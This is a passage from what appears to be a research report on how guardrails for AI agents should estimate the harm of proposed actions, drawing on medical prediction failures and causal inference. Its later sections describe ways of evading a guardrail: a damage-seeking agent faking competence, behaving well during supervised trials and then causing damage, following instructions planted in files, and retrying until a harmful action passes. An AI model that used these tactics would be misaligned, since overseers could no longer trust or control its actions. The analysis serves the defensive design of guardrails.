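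The main designs estimate the following quantities:

| Design | Quantity estimated | Source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian oracle (Bengio and colleagues, 2024) | Conditional probability of harm under a cautious but plausible theory | Observed transitions, including the choices of whoever produced them |
| Disinterested predictor (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) | Increase in the log-odds of harm from do(abstain) to do(release) | A fixed set of statements, plus training on interventional queries |
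| Probabilistic shield (Jansen and colleagues) | Lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state after the action | A transition model, partly learned from observed behaviour |
| ReGuard (Pandya and colleagues) | Smallest margin to failure after the action, followed by the best fallback | Simulated runs in which the learner chose the actions |
| ProbGuard (Wang and Wei) | Probability of staying safe from the current state, with no action specified | Recorded runs of the monitored agent |

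## Has trusting conditional estimates let harmful actions through in practice?

Conditional estimates have led people to take harmful actions, or nearly take them, and the best-documented cases are from medicine and public services. Hormone therapy is the clearest case in which doctors acted on a misleading estimate. In most of the other cases, someone caught the error before anyone relied on the estimate, or researchers found it by reanalysing old records. Nobody is known to have been hurt in those cases, but they show what a guardrail would have approved. Hidden confounding explains only some of the cases. In several, the estimate was accurate for the recorded action, but people used it to judge a different action.

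### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the 1990s, a project at the University of Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died, from 78 American hospitals. Such a model works much like a guardrail, where the proposed action is sending the patient home, the context is what doctors find soon after the patient arrives, and the harm is death.

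The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of only about 1% among patients classed as low-risk. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, achieved this by penalizing a death in the low-risk group 30 times as heavily as a needless "high risk" label. The resulting rules classed 1,521 of 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 15 of those died.

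*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Outside hospital, their risk would have been much higher. The selection policy was the doctors' habit of treating asthmatic patients more intensively, and the estimate ignored the effect of that extra care. A guardrail that trusted the estimate would have approved sending these patients home.

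Every patient in the data was in hospital, so the data held no information about P(death | home, c). The project used the risk of death in hospital instead. Cooper and colleagues state that this requires assuming that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. More records of the same kind would not have exposed the error, and the neural network's error rate had already levelled off after about 3,000 training cases. Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to randomise patients between home and hospital, and suggested instead randomising which doctors could consult the model.

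The error never affected patient care. On one dataset the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than one who survived, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The team still decided not to use the networks on patients. The readable rules contained the asthma error, so the networks presumably did too, perhaps along with other errors that nobody could see.

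When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer, readable model to the same records, asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two problems the original project had not recognised. They propose deleting such a term or having an expert redraw it. This stops asthma from lowering the predicted risk, but it relies on an expert's judgement in place of the missing data on home treatment.

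*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used a later dataset that did include patients treated at home. It also widened the definition of harm to include going into intensive care with respiratory failure, even if the patient survived. But its models used facts available before the admission decision, so their estimates still averaged over home and hospital care as doctors had assigned them.

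The underlying mistake is common. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh et al., 2024) cites a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a type of heart-lung machine. All 58 used only patients who had received the treatment, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

### Treatments that looked harmful or protective

A model that includes the treatment can still give a misleading estimate of its effect if it omits a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. The PREDICT study in New Zealand modelled cardiovascular disease in more than 400,000 people. For one hypothetical woman, according to van Geloven and colleagues, the model gives a five-year risk of 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she does not. The likely reason is that doctors prescribe these drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure,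 which raises later risk but is not in the model. A guardrail that compared the two figures would approve stopping her medication. The covariance is positive, as it was for restarts of failing databases.

Policymakers made a similar mistake during the covid-19 pandemic. In a model fitted to the records of more than 17 million British adults, current smokers had a lower risk of dying from covid than non-smokers. The researchers warned against interpreting this causally, but policymakers at first thought smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that the model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with the same lung disease hides any harm smoking does by causing that disease.

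Doctors prescribed hormones after the menopause to protect the heart, partly because of conditional estimates like those from the Nurses' Health Study, which followed American nurses by questionnaire and compared those who took hormones with those who did not. *Postmenopausal Estrogen and Progestin Use and the Risk of Cardiovascular Disease* (Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues, 1996) covers 59,337 of these women, followed for up to 16 years. After adjustment for other risk factors, the risk of major coronary heart disease was 0.39 times as high in women taking oestrogen with progestin as in women taking no hormones.

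The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to the two hormones or a placebo. Its investigators stopped the trial in 2002, after following the women for an average of 5.2 years. Coronary heart disease was 1.29 times as frequent in the hormone group, which also had more strokes and breast cancers.

Women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and better off, and the adjustment may not have captured this fully, but confounding does not explain the whole gap. *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed the nurses' records as if they came from a series of trials, comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not. In this analysis, the relative risk was 1.42 in the first two years and 0.96 over the whole period. It was 0.84 for women who started within ten years of the menopause and 1.12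 for the rest, although none of these figures differs clearly from 1.

Hernán and colleagues concluded that the length of follow-up and the time since menopause could explain most of the disagreement with the trial. Many women in the trial began hormones long after menopause, while the nurses typically began close to it. The earlier analysis had also compared non-users with current users, many of whom had already come through the risky first years. Doctors approved starting hormones late based on records that were mostly of women continuing a treatment they had begun early.

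### Accurate models that make outcomes worse

A model can stay accurate by the usual measure while decisions based on it do harm. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hospital that wants to offer palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients, so it reserves the treatment for those with the best predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse survival, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

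For example, suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The hospital has treated everyone so far, so a model fitted to its records correctly predicts survival probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the hospital now treats only patients whose predicted probability is above 0.5, survival among those with fast-growing tumours falls to 20%, and overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. Yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

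There is no confounding in this example, because the policy was to treat everyone. The predictions are also correct interventional estimates of what happens with radiotherapy, but they leave out what happens without it. The hospital needed the figure of 0.2 but approved withholding treatment on the basis of 0.4.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove general conditions for a yes-or-no feature x, such as whether the tumour grows fast, and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. Let Y₁ and Y₀ be the outcomes with and without treatment, where 1 is the good outcome. Withdrawing treatment from a group harms it exactly when

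P(Y₁ = 1 | x) > P(Y₀ = 1 | x).

If the mix of patients stays the same, the AUC cannot fall after deployment as long as treatment never makes either group worse and the new policy treats only patients with favourable predictions. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past records, so validation on those records cannot rule out harm.

In the example, the model loses calibration, meaning that its predicted rates no longer match the actual ones. It still predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. In this setting, a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated only if the new policy leaves treatment unchanged or changes it only where it has no effect. Losing calibration is therefore a sign that the policy's decisions affect outcomes, but it does not show whether they help.

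A beneficial model's AUC can also fall. If the model prompts doctors to treat high-risk patients who used to go untreated, those patients do better and become harder to distinguish from the rest. A guardrail that prevents harm could look less accurate for the same reason.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues support these results with simulations, in which some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. They used no patient data, and their proofs do not cover past policies that already varied from patient to patient.

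### Screening calls to a child-abuse hotline

Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate each call or screen it out. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) used more than 30,000 calls to train two models to predict whether someone would report the family again within six months. They trained the "observational" model on all the calls, without accounting for whether an investigation had followed, and the "counterfactual" model only on calls that staff had screened out.

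Staff tended to investigate the calls that seemed most dangerous, and the investigations and services that followed prevented some of the harm. The observational model therefore gave low scores to families whom this help had made safer, and would have screened out their calls. If half of all calls were investigated, as they were at the time, it would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which the authorities later placed the child outside the home, compared with 27% for the counterfactual model. The observational model predicted placement with an AUC of 0.48, and the counterfactual model with an AUC of 0.62. Placement is an imperfect check because it depends on social workers' judgement as well as the danger to the child.

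Ordinary testing would have picked the wrong model. Judged against what happened after each call, the observational model looked better, because past interventions had shaped both its predictions and the outcomes. Coston and colleagues instead evaluated the models against the risk without an investigation. They estimate its average over n calls as

(1/n) Σᵢ [ŝ₀(Xᵢ) + (1 − Tᵢ)(Yᵢ − ŝ₀(Xᵢ)) / (1 − π̂(Xᵢ))].

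Here ŝ₀(Xᵢ) is the predicted risk for call i without an investigation, Tᵢ is 1 if staff investigated and 0 otherwise, Yᵢ is the outcome, and π̂(Xᵢ) is the estimated probability of an investigation. The second term corrects the predictions using the screened-out calls, and gives the most weight to those staff would usually have investigated. The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it works if either ŝ₀ or π̂ is right. In a simulation, harm occurred in 17% of cases but would have occurred in 40% without intervention. Ordinary evaluation ranked the two models being compared in the wrong order, and the doubly robust evaluation came closest to the truth.

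The counterfactual model is still a conditional estimate, P(H | screened out, c), so it relies on the recorded features including every common cause of the screening decision and the harm. Coston and colleagues think this assumption may be reasonable with more than 1,000 features per call, though they are less optimistic about such hotlines in their work on runtime confounding.

### When the conditional estimate is the right one

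A conditional prediction can be correct and useful as long as people keep choosing actions in the same way. *From algorithms to action* (2024) describes such a prediction as the chance of an outcome if doctors keep choosing treatments as they always have. In slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says the pneumonia model is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die under their usual care, and its forecast need not change that care.

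Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, say it is an overstatement to call any non-causal prediction model futile at best and harmful at worst. They argue that clinical prediction models are meant to estimate a person's probability of an outcome, and that the predictors need not be causes. That is a fair defence of forecasting, but it does not cover the cases above, where the purpose was to choose an action. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* accepts that risk prediction can help with triage, but warns that it can fail once interventions change the process that produced the data. Even triage is not always safe, because the pneumonia project was a triage project.

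Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. British doctors use QRISK3, a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, when deciding whether to prescribe statins. As van Geloven and colleagues explain, its developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up. A patient may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later took statins. If a doctor withholds statins because of that forecast, it no longer applies.

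The same could happen to the backup guardrail. If operators stopped checking for a fresh copy because they relied on its approvals, the harm rate would rise from 0.069 towards 0.305, and nothing in the guardrail's context would show the change.

### Prediction under intervention

Medical researchers instead recommend prediction under intervention, which means estimating a patient's risk under each treatment option. Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to state in advance which decision a model should support and to choose the estimate that suits it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* lists suitable methods, including inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. Randomised trials provide the best training data, but developers can also use observational records if they adjust for confounders.

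*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applied such models to the records of 4 million people in Britain. The models estimate risk under several preventive interventions at once and give causally consistent estimates at repeated visits. The calibration error, an index of the typical gap between predicted and observed risk, was 0.005 for one version and 0.001 for a two-part version. Agreement with observed outcomes supports the forecasts, but it cannot by itself confirm the risk under treatments that people did not receive.

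Even a correct interventional estimate may not improve outcomes. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates the use of a model from the clinician's decision and the treatment the patient gets. The same model with the same threshold can lead to different outcomes if any of these steps differs. An AI guardrail's effect also depends on what happens after it blocks an action, such as whether the agent stops or tries another route.

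*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* therefore recommends testing whether care guided by a model is better than usual care. If a randomised trial isn't possible, researchers can emulate one. They write down the trial they would have run, including who is eligible, which action the model's output triggers and when follow-up begins. They then reproduce it as closely as they can in existing records. Hernán and colleagues did something close to this with the nurses.

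Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and withholds it from others. They also criticise American and European regulators for guidance that focuses monitoring on predictive performance. A company could test an agent guardrail similarly by switching it on for randomly chosen teams and comparing the total harm in each group, including any harm from blocking necessary actions.

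## Should the agent's choice of an action count as evidence of harm?

An agent's choice of an action is evidence about harm whenever the agent may know or respond to something that the guardrail cannot observe. This evidence can raise or lower the estimate of harm. A proposal to delete a backup is reassuring if the agent checks for a fresh copy before proposing it, and alarming if the agent is looking for data to destroy. Each case in the hospital and hotline records contained one event, the action that someone took. With a guardrail, there can be two events, because the agent first proposes an action and the action is then executed only if the guardrail allows it. The guardrail observes the proposal and controls the execution, so it should estimate harm by conditioning on the proposal and intervening on the execution.

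### A formula for proposed actions

Let A′ be the action the agent proposes and A the action that takes place. The quantity a guardrail needs is

P(H | A′ = a, do(A = a), c),

the probability of harm if the guardrail lets a go ahead, given that this agent asked to do a in this context. As before, U covers every hidden factor that affects both the choice and the harm. Suppose also that a proposal has no effect on harm unless the action goes ahead. The estimate then follows in three steps.

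Averaging over the hidden situations gives

Σ_u P(H | A′ = a, do(A = a), u, c) P(u | A′ = a, do(A = a), c).

Once the action, the hidden situation and the context are fixed, it makes no difference to the harm who proposed the action, so the first factor is just P(H | a, u, c). Execution comes after U and cannot change it, so the second factor is P(u | A′ = a, c). Bayes' rule then expresses this second factor through the selection policy of the proposing agent, π(a | u, c), which is the probability that the agent proposes a when the hidden situation is u. The result is

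P(H | A′ = a, do(A = a), c) = Σ_u P(H | a, u, c) π(a | u, c) P(u | c) / Σ_u π(a | u, c) P(u | c).

This has the same form as the conditional estimate, but it uses the selection policy of the agent now making the proposal instead of the policy of whoever produced the records.

Once the guardrail conditions on the proposal, the conditional and interventional estimates of harm agree. The only back-door path from execution to harm, A ← A′ ← U → H, runs through the proposal. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same structure with an "intended" and a "realised" action, and note that conditioning on the intended action blocks the path. Schulte and Poupart's condition also holds, because the guardrail's rule decides whether the action goes ahead and the guardrail has access to everything that enters the rule. The condition fails if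 a human reviewer sometimes overrules the guardrail because of information outside the context.

The purely interventional estimate leaves the proposal out. It is an average over everything the agent might have proposed:

P(H | do(A = a), c) = Σ_a′ P(H | A′ = a′, do(A = a), c) P(A′ = a′ | c).

This average includes situations in which the agent would have proposed a different action or none at all. A guardrail never has to decide about action a in those situations, because the agent has not proposed it. Using the proposal as evidence is also less controversial than treating one's own choice as evidence, because the guardrail is judging the agent's choice rather than its own. The disputes over Newcomb-type problems are about treating one's own choice as evidence.

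### Three agents proposing the same deletion

The backup example, whose numbers are made up, shows how much the selection policy matters. A fresh copy exists half the time, and deletion leads to harm with probability 0.01 if it does and 0.6 if it does not. Three agents send the guardrail an identical command in an identical context:

| Agent | Chance of proposing deletion if a fresh copy exists | Chance if none exists | Share of its proposals with no fresh copy | Probability of harm given the proposal |
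|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks for a fresh copy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.069 |
| Has no extra knowledge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.305 |
| Seeks damage | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.541 |

The same command is almost eight times as dangerous from the last agent as from the first. With a threshold of 0.1, a guardrail should allow the deletion only for the agent that checks. An agent that proposes a deletion whenever the disk is full has the same risk as the middle agent, which chooses at random, as long as a full disk is equally likely whether or not a fresh copy exists.

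Only the ratio of the two chances matters. If an agent is k times as likely to propose the deletion when a fresh copy exists as when none does, the probability of harm is

(0.01k + 0.6) / (k + 1).

The risk falls below 0.1 when k exceeds about 5.6. If the agent checks carelessly, and is only five times as likely to propose the deletion when it is safe as when it is unsafe, the risk is still 0.108. A guardrail therefore needs an estimate of how well the agent checks, not just evidence that it checks.

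### A dangerous upload with a low interventional estimate

In the backup example, the interventional estimate errs on the side of caution for the agent that checks. It can also miss a serious danger. Suppose an agent proposes to upload a software package to a public server. The upload is harmful only if the package has a hidden flaw, which is true of 5% of packages, and uploading a flawed package causes harm with probability 0.9. The agent proposes the upload with probability 0.8 if the flaw exists and 0.02 if it does not. The agent need not be malicious. Whoever planted the flaw may also have planted an instruction to upload the package, in a file that the agent reads and the guardrail never receives. With these made-up numbers, the expected counts in 10,000 situations are as follows:

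| | Flaw | No flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Proposals to upload | 400 | 190 | 590 |
| Harms if every proposed upload goes ahead | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| Harms if someone uploaded in every situation | 450 | 0 | 450 |

The interventional estimate is 450/10,000 = 0.045, and the estimate given the proposal is 360/590, or about 0.61. A guardrail that uses the interventional estimate with a threshold of 0.1 passes all 590 uploads. It would predict about 27 harms from them, but 360 would occur.

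The interventional estimate is correct that 4.5% of uploads would cause harm if someone imposed them at random. It is low because it includes the 9,410 situations in which the agent does not propose the upload, where imposing it would cause harm less than 1% of the time. The agent's proposal is strong evidence of a flaw, because the agent is 40 times as likely to propose the upload when the flaw exists. The proposal raises the odds of a flaw from 1:19 to 40:19, which is a probability of 0.68.

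All the harm in this example comes from the upload, so blocking it prevents the harm. But an agent may also propose an action to fix a problem that has already started. In that case, a high estimate of harm is not enough to show that blocking the action would help.

### The effect of treatment on the treated

Statisticians and economists have long studied the same quantity as the "effect of treatment on the treated". As *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) explains, this is the effect on the people who receive a treatment, as opposed to people whom an experimenter assigns to it at random. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, credit the idea to work by Heckman and Robb in the mid-1980s and write it as

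P(Y_x | x′),

where Y_x is the outcome that would follow if someone set the action to x, and x′ is the action that the person would naturally have taken. For a guardrail, x′ is the proposal, x is what the guardrail lets happen, and Y is whether harm occurs.

If x and x′ are the same action, the quantity can be computed from ordinary records. When people carry out the action they chose, the recorded outcome is the outcome of that action, so P(Y_x | x) = P(Y | x) by the consistency rule. If x and x′ differ, the records contain no cases in which people chose one action and carried out the other, and Raghavan and Bareinboim note that the quantity is not identifiable in general. A guardrail therefore needs only the same-action quantity to estimate the risk of allowing a proposed action, but it needs the different-action quantity to predict what will happen if it replaces that action with another.

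Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2022), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, develop this into a method for combining an algorithm with a doctor. They distinguish the "natural value" of a treatment, which is what the doctor would choose if nobody intervened, from the value that a decision rule assigns. In their example, a rule decides which patients go to intensive care. Someone first asks the doctor whether they would admit the patient if the decision were theirs, and the rule uses the answer as an input alongside age, sex and clinical measurements. The doctor may have noticed something about the patient that the measurements missed, and the answer carries some of that information even if the doctor cannot explain it.

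Stensrud and colleagues prove that the best rule using the doctor's answer is never worse on average than the best rule without it, because a rule that receives the answer can ignore it. If there is no hidden confounding, the two rules are identical and asking the doctor gains nothing. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove a similar result for an agent that takes its own first inclination into account. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) points out that, conversely, a human decision-maker can use an AI system's recommendation as evidence about data available only to that system.

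These results support using the proposal, but they assume that the rule has the right probabilities. Stensrud and colleagues also assume that the doctor's answer matches what the doctor would have done. A guardrail has one advantage over the intensive-care rule, because the agent's proposed action will happen if the guardrail passes it, whereas the doctor only answers a hypothetical question. There is no similar reason to trust the explanation that an agent attaches to its proposal.

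### The greedy casino

Neither of the two familiar estimates may be enough to find the best action. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, show this with an imaginary casino whose slot machines must by law pay out at least 30% of the time. The casino has two new machines, M1 and M2, and knows that players' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking. Each is true half the time, independently of the other. The players don't know that these things influence them. The machines can detect both and set their payout rates accordingly:

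| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.10 (players' choice) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 (players' choice) |
| M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 (players' choice) | 0.20 (players' choice) | 0.40 |

Players who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. State inspectors send randomly chosen players to randomly chosen machines and find a payout rate of 30% on both, so the casino passes the inspection. The two machines look equally good both in the records of ordinary play and in the randomised experiment. Yet players who always choose the machine they are not inclined towards win 45% of the time. For example, players inclined towards M1 are either sober with no blinking, when M2 pays out 50% of the time, or drunk with blinking, when it pays out 40% of the time.

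With two actions, we can work out the 45% without knowing anything about drink or lights. Half the players are inclined towards M1 and half towards M2. The randomised payout of M2 is the average of its payouts across the two groups, so 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, where q is M2's payout for players inclined towards M1. This gives q = 0.45. The same calculation on the backup records gives 0.305 = 0.5 × 0.069 + 0.5 × q, or q = 0.541. Here q is the risk of imposing a deletion where the careful operators decided against one. It equals the risk from the damage-seeking agent because that agent proposes deletions in the same pattern as the operators declined them.

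Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl recommend choosing the action a with the highest expected payout given the inclination x, E(Y_a | X = x). They tested this in 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each and measured regret, the winnings lost compared with always choosing the best machine. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that chooses each option in proportion to its probability of being the best, did not use the inclination and had an average regret of about 150, as much as choosing at random. A version that used the inclination as context had a regret of 11.03. A third version, which also started with the recorded payouts of players who followed their inclination, had a regret of 0.94.

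In a second set of payout rates, the two sources of data contradict each other. M1 has the higher payout rate in the records (0.40 against 0.15), but M2 has a slightly higher rate in a randomised experiment (0.375 against 0.35). Playing against one's inclination is again the best strategy and wins 45% of the time on average.

People testing AI agents could realistically make the inspectors' mistake. An attacker who knows which actions an agent tends to take can arrange an environment so that those actions are the dangerous ones. A test that imposes randomly chosen actions in that environment could find an acceptable level of harm, even though the actions the agent itself proposes would cause much more.

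### Experiments that record the proposal

Players' inclinations are usually invisible, so Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl suggest interrupting people just before they act. The experimenter records what they were about to do, then randomises the action separately within each group of people with the same intention. An ordinary randomised trial replaces the natural choice without recording it. Raghavan and Bareinboim call the version that records it "counterfactual randomization". They show that it lets an experimenter sample directly from P(Y_x, X), the joint distribution of the imposed action's result and the natural choice, something researchers had generally thought impossible. Some medical studies, called patient preference trials, already do something similar. In the modern version that Stensrud and colleagues describe, patients say which treatment they prefer and are then randomly assigned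 to the treatment, the control or their preference.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) cautions that being able to observe an agent's intended action before it is carried out is an assumption about the experimental set-up and does not follow from the causal graph. A guardrail easily meets this assumption because it receives every proposal before the agent acts. In a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, a designer could record each proposal and randomly allow or block it. The designer could also impose actions that the agent did not propose, and so measure the harm for each combination of proposal and action.

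Outside a sandbox, each situation produces only one outcome. Raghavan and Bareinboim treat it as a basic constraint that nobody can run the same case through the same process twice under different conditions. As a result, nobody can observe whether an action blocked by a deployed guardrail would have caused harm. If the guardrail blocks every proposal of a certain kind, it stops receiving data about them, and an overestimate of their harm may persist indefinitely.

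### Whose records the estimate comes from

The conditional estimate is correct if the records come from the same agent under the same conditions. The same selection policy then produced both the records and the new proposal, so by the consistency rule, the harm rate in the records applies to the proposal. If the upload agent had already made 590 uploads without a guardrail, about 61% of them would have ended in harm, and a guardrail could estimate this rate from the records without information about the flaw. This requirement is demanding because the conditions include the agent's model, instructions and tools, the kinds of task it receives, and how often each hidden situation occurs.

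The interventional estimate is correct if the agent's choice does not depend on U within the context. This holds if the agent has no information that the guardrail lacks, as in the exploding bandit, or if its extra information is irrelevant to the harm.

Both estimates can be wrong when they come from records of other people's actions. Suppose the upload guardrail learns from staff who scan packages before deciding whether to upload them. They upload with probability 0.02 if there is a flaw and 0.8 if there is not, and about 0.12% of their uploads cause harm. A designer who suspects hidden confounding and correctly estimates the interventional probability gets 4.5%, but the risk from the agent's own proposals is 61%. Correcting for confounding removes the influence of the staff's policy from the estimate, but doesn't account for how the agent chooses when to upload.

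A small example in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) shows how records of well-informed people's choices can make an algorithm that replaces them look better than it is. Two hidden situations are equally likely. If we count the outcomes as savings, the first option saves 2 in the first situation and nothing in the second, while the second option saves nothing in the first and 1 in the second. People who pick the better option 80% of the time save 1.2 on average. In their records, the first option saves an average of 1.6, so an algorithm that ignores confounding would always choose it and save only 1.0 on average, less than the people it replaced. The 1.6 was correct for the cases in which people chose the first option, but it was partly due to their judgement.

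The Bayesian oracle of Bengio and colleagues has the same weakness if its data come from someone other than the agent it guards, because even the true theory then contains the wrong policy for the agent's next proposal. One remedy is to add a variable for who is proposing the action and let the theories differ on how each proposer chooses. The guardrail then needs some data on the new agent, or a prior belief about it, before it can use the proposal as evidence about harm.

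### Misplaced trust in the agent

The most serious objection to treating the agent's proposal as evidence is that the guardrail may be wrong about the agent. If its estimate assumes that the agent checks for fresh copies, it puts the risk of a deletion at 0.069 and allows it. If the agent is actually seeking damage, the risk is 0.541. A guardrail that ignored the proposal would have put the risk at 0.305 and blocked the deletion. Trust lowers the estimate most when the agent appears most competent, so an agent that intends harm has a strong incentive to appear competent.

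A guardrail can allow for this by treating the type of agent as one more hidden factor. Suppose it assigns probability w to the agent that checks and 1 − w to the one that seeks damage. Both propose a deletion half the time overall, so the proposal does not reveal which agent it is. The estimate is then

0.069w + 0.541(1 − w),

which is below the threshold of 0.1 only if w is above 0.934. The guardrail must be more than 93% sure that the agent is careful before it allows the deletion.

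A track record can raise this confidence too quickly. Suppose a designer starts with w = 0.5 and lets the agent delete backups in supervised trials. A deletion is harmless with probability 0.931 for the careful agent and 0.459 for the damaging one, so each harmless deletion roughly doubles the odds that the agent is careful. After four in a row, w is 0.944 and the estimate of harm is 0.095, which is low enough for the guardrail to allow the next deletion. An agent that always seeks damage would pass all four trials only about 4% of the time, but one that checked for copies during the trials and sought damage afterwards would pass 75% of the time. The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way after the trials, which the trials cannot test.

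It would be safer for the guardrail to use the proposal only to raise its estimate above the interventional one. This would catch the dangerous upload if the guardrail had enough information about the agent's policy, and it would stop a damaging agent from benefiting from misplaced trust. However, it would also block every deletion proposed by an agent that really does check. Where possible, it is better to ask the agent for the evidence itself, such as the location of the fresh copy. The guardrail can verify this evidence and add it to its context, so its estimate no longer depends on what kind of agent proposed the action.

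Ignoring the proposal still requires trust. Using 0.045 for the upload amounts to assuming that the agent's reasons for proposing it are unrelated to the flaw. That is a strong assumption when the agent reads files the guardrail cannot access, and in this example it leads the guardrail to allow the harm.

### Unknown and changing policies

Often nobody knows the agent's selection policy, and watching the agent may not reveal it. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) compared two agents trained to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze with a grass or sand floor. One agent had trained only in mazes where each type of floor was always paired with the same reward side, and the other had trained on every combination. In mazes that kept this pairing, both agents went left 99.6% of the time when the reward was on the left, so they looked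 equally good.

Déletang and colleagues then moved the reward independently of the floor. The second agent still found a reward on the left 99.6% of the time, but the first went left only 53.6% of the time. The first agent had learned to follow the floor, and records of normal operation could not have shown this. A guardrail's designer can run a similar experiment on the selection policy in the backup example by adding or removing the fresh copy in a sandbox, keeping everything else the same, and counting how often the agent proposes a deletion in each case. These counts estimate π(a | u, c) directly. The method works only for hidden factors the designer has thought of, and only if the agent behaves in the sandbox as it does in use.

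The way an agent selects actions can also change. If an update removed the tool the agent used to look for fresh copies, its commands would look the same, but twenty deletions would cause about six losses instead of the one or two the guardrail predicted. The interventional estimate would stay at 0.305 because it leaves out the agent's policy, which is an advantage. A guardrail that treats the agent's proposal as evidence should at least have the agent's version in its context. A new version has no records at first, so the guardrail would have to start with a broad prior or new trials.

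The guardrail may change the policy. In *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) describe this problem for doctors and patients who face a series of decisions. Once an algorithm makes the decisions, people have little reason to think about what they would have chosen, and their stated intentions may become unreliable after the algorithm has overruled them several times. Few experiments record such intentions. For example, a trial with 630 patients tested sequences of treatments for chronic back pain but did not record what the physicians would have recommended.

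Laurendeau and colleagues propose letting people make their own choices until switching to an algorithm becomes better. From then on, the algorithm uses the choices people made up to the switch and collects no new ones. Information about intentions therefore comes only from the period when people still acted on them. Laurendeau and colleagues show that the best rule of this kind does at least as well on average as either the people or the best conventional algorithm alone.

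Something similar may apply to agents. The first action an agent proposes in a task shows what it would have done without the guardrail, if it did not anticipate a block. Its proposals after a block follow a different policy. In OSGuard, for example, a blocked agent receives an explanation and tries again from the same state. A guardrail that learned the agent's policy only from first proposals has no basis for applying that policy to the second attempt.

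### Selection among the actions that pass

An agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes can cause more harm than the guardrail estimates, even if the estimates are right on average. Each estimate contains some error, and the dangerous actions that pass are those whose harm the guardrail has underestimated. If the agent's goal sometimes conflicts with safety, and it chooses the passing action that best serves that goal, it will tend to choose one of these underestimated actions. This tendency becomes stronger the more alternatives the agent can try.

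The agent does not have to intend any of this. If it is rewarded during training for completing tasks while a guardrail is running, it may learn ways of doing or describing things that get past the guardrail, even without representing it. Bengio and colleagues list a version of this problem among their open questions, asking how to ensure that the agent proposing actions "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator".

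Switching from a conditional to an interventional estimate does not solve this, since both contain errors that an agent can exploit. The guardrail's error acts as a hidden confounder because it is related to an action's true harm, given the guardrail's estimate, and also influences which action the agent proposes. A proposal that follows many blocked attempts is therefore evidence that the guardrail's estimate is too low. Records of the same agent reflect this effect only if the same guardrail was running when they were produced. After the guardrail changes, the agent can begin to exploit a new set of errors.

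## What do evidential and causal decision theory imply for a guardrail?

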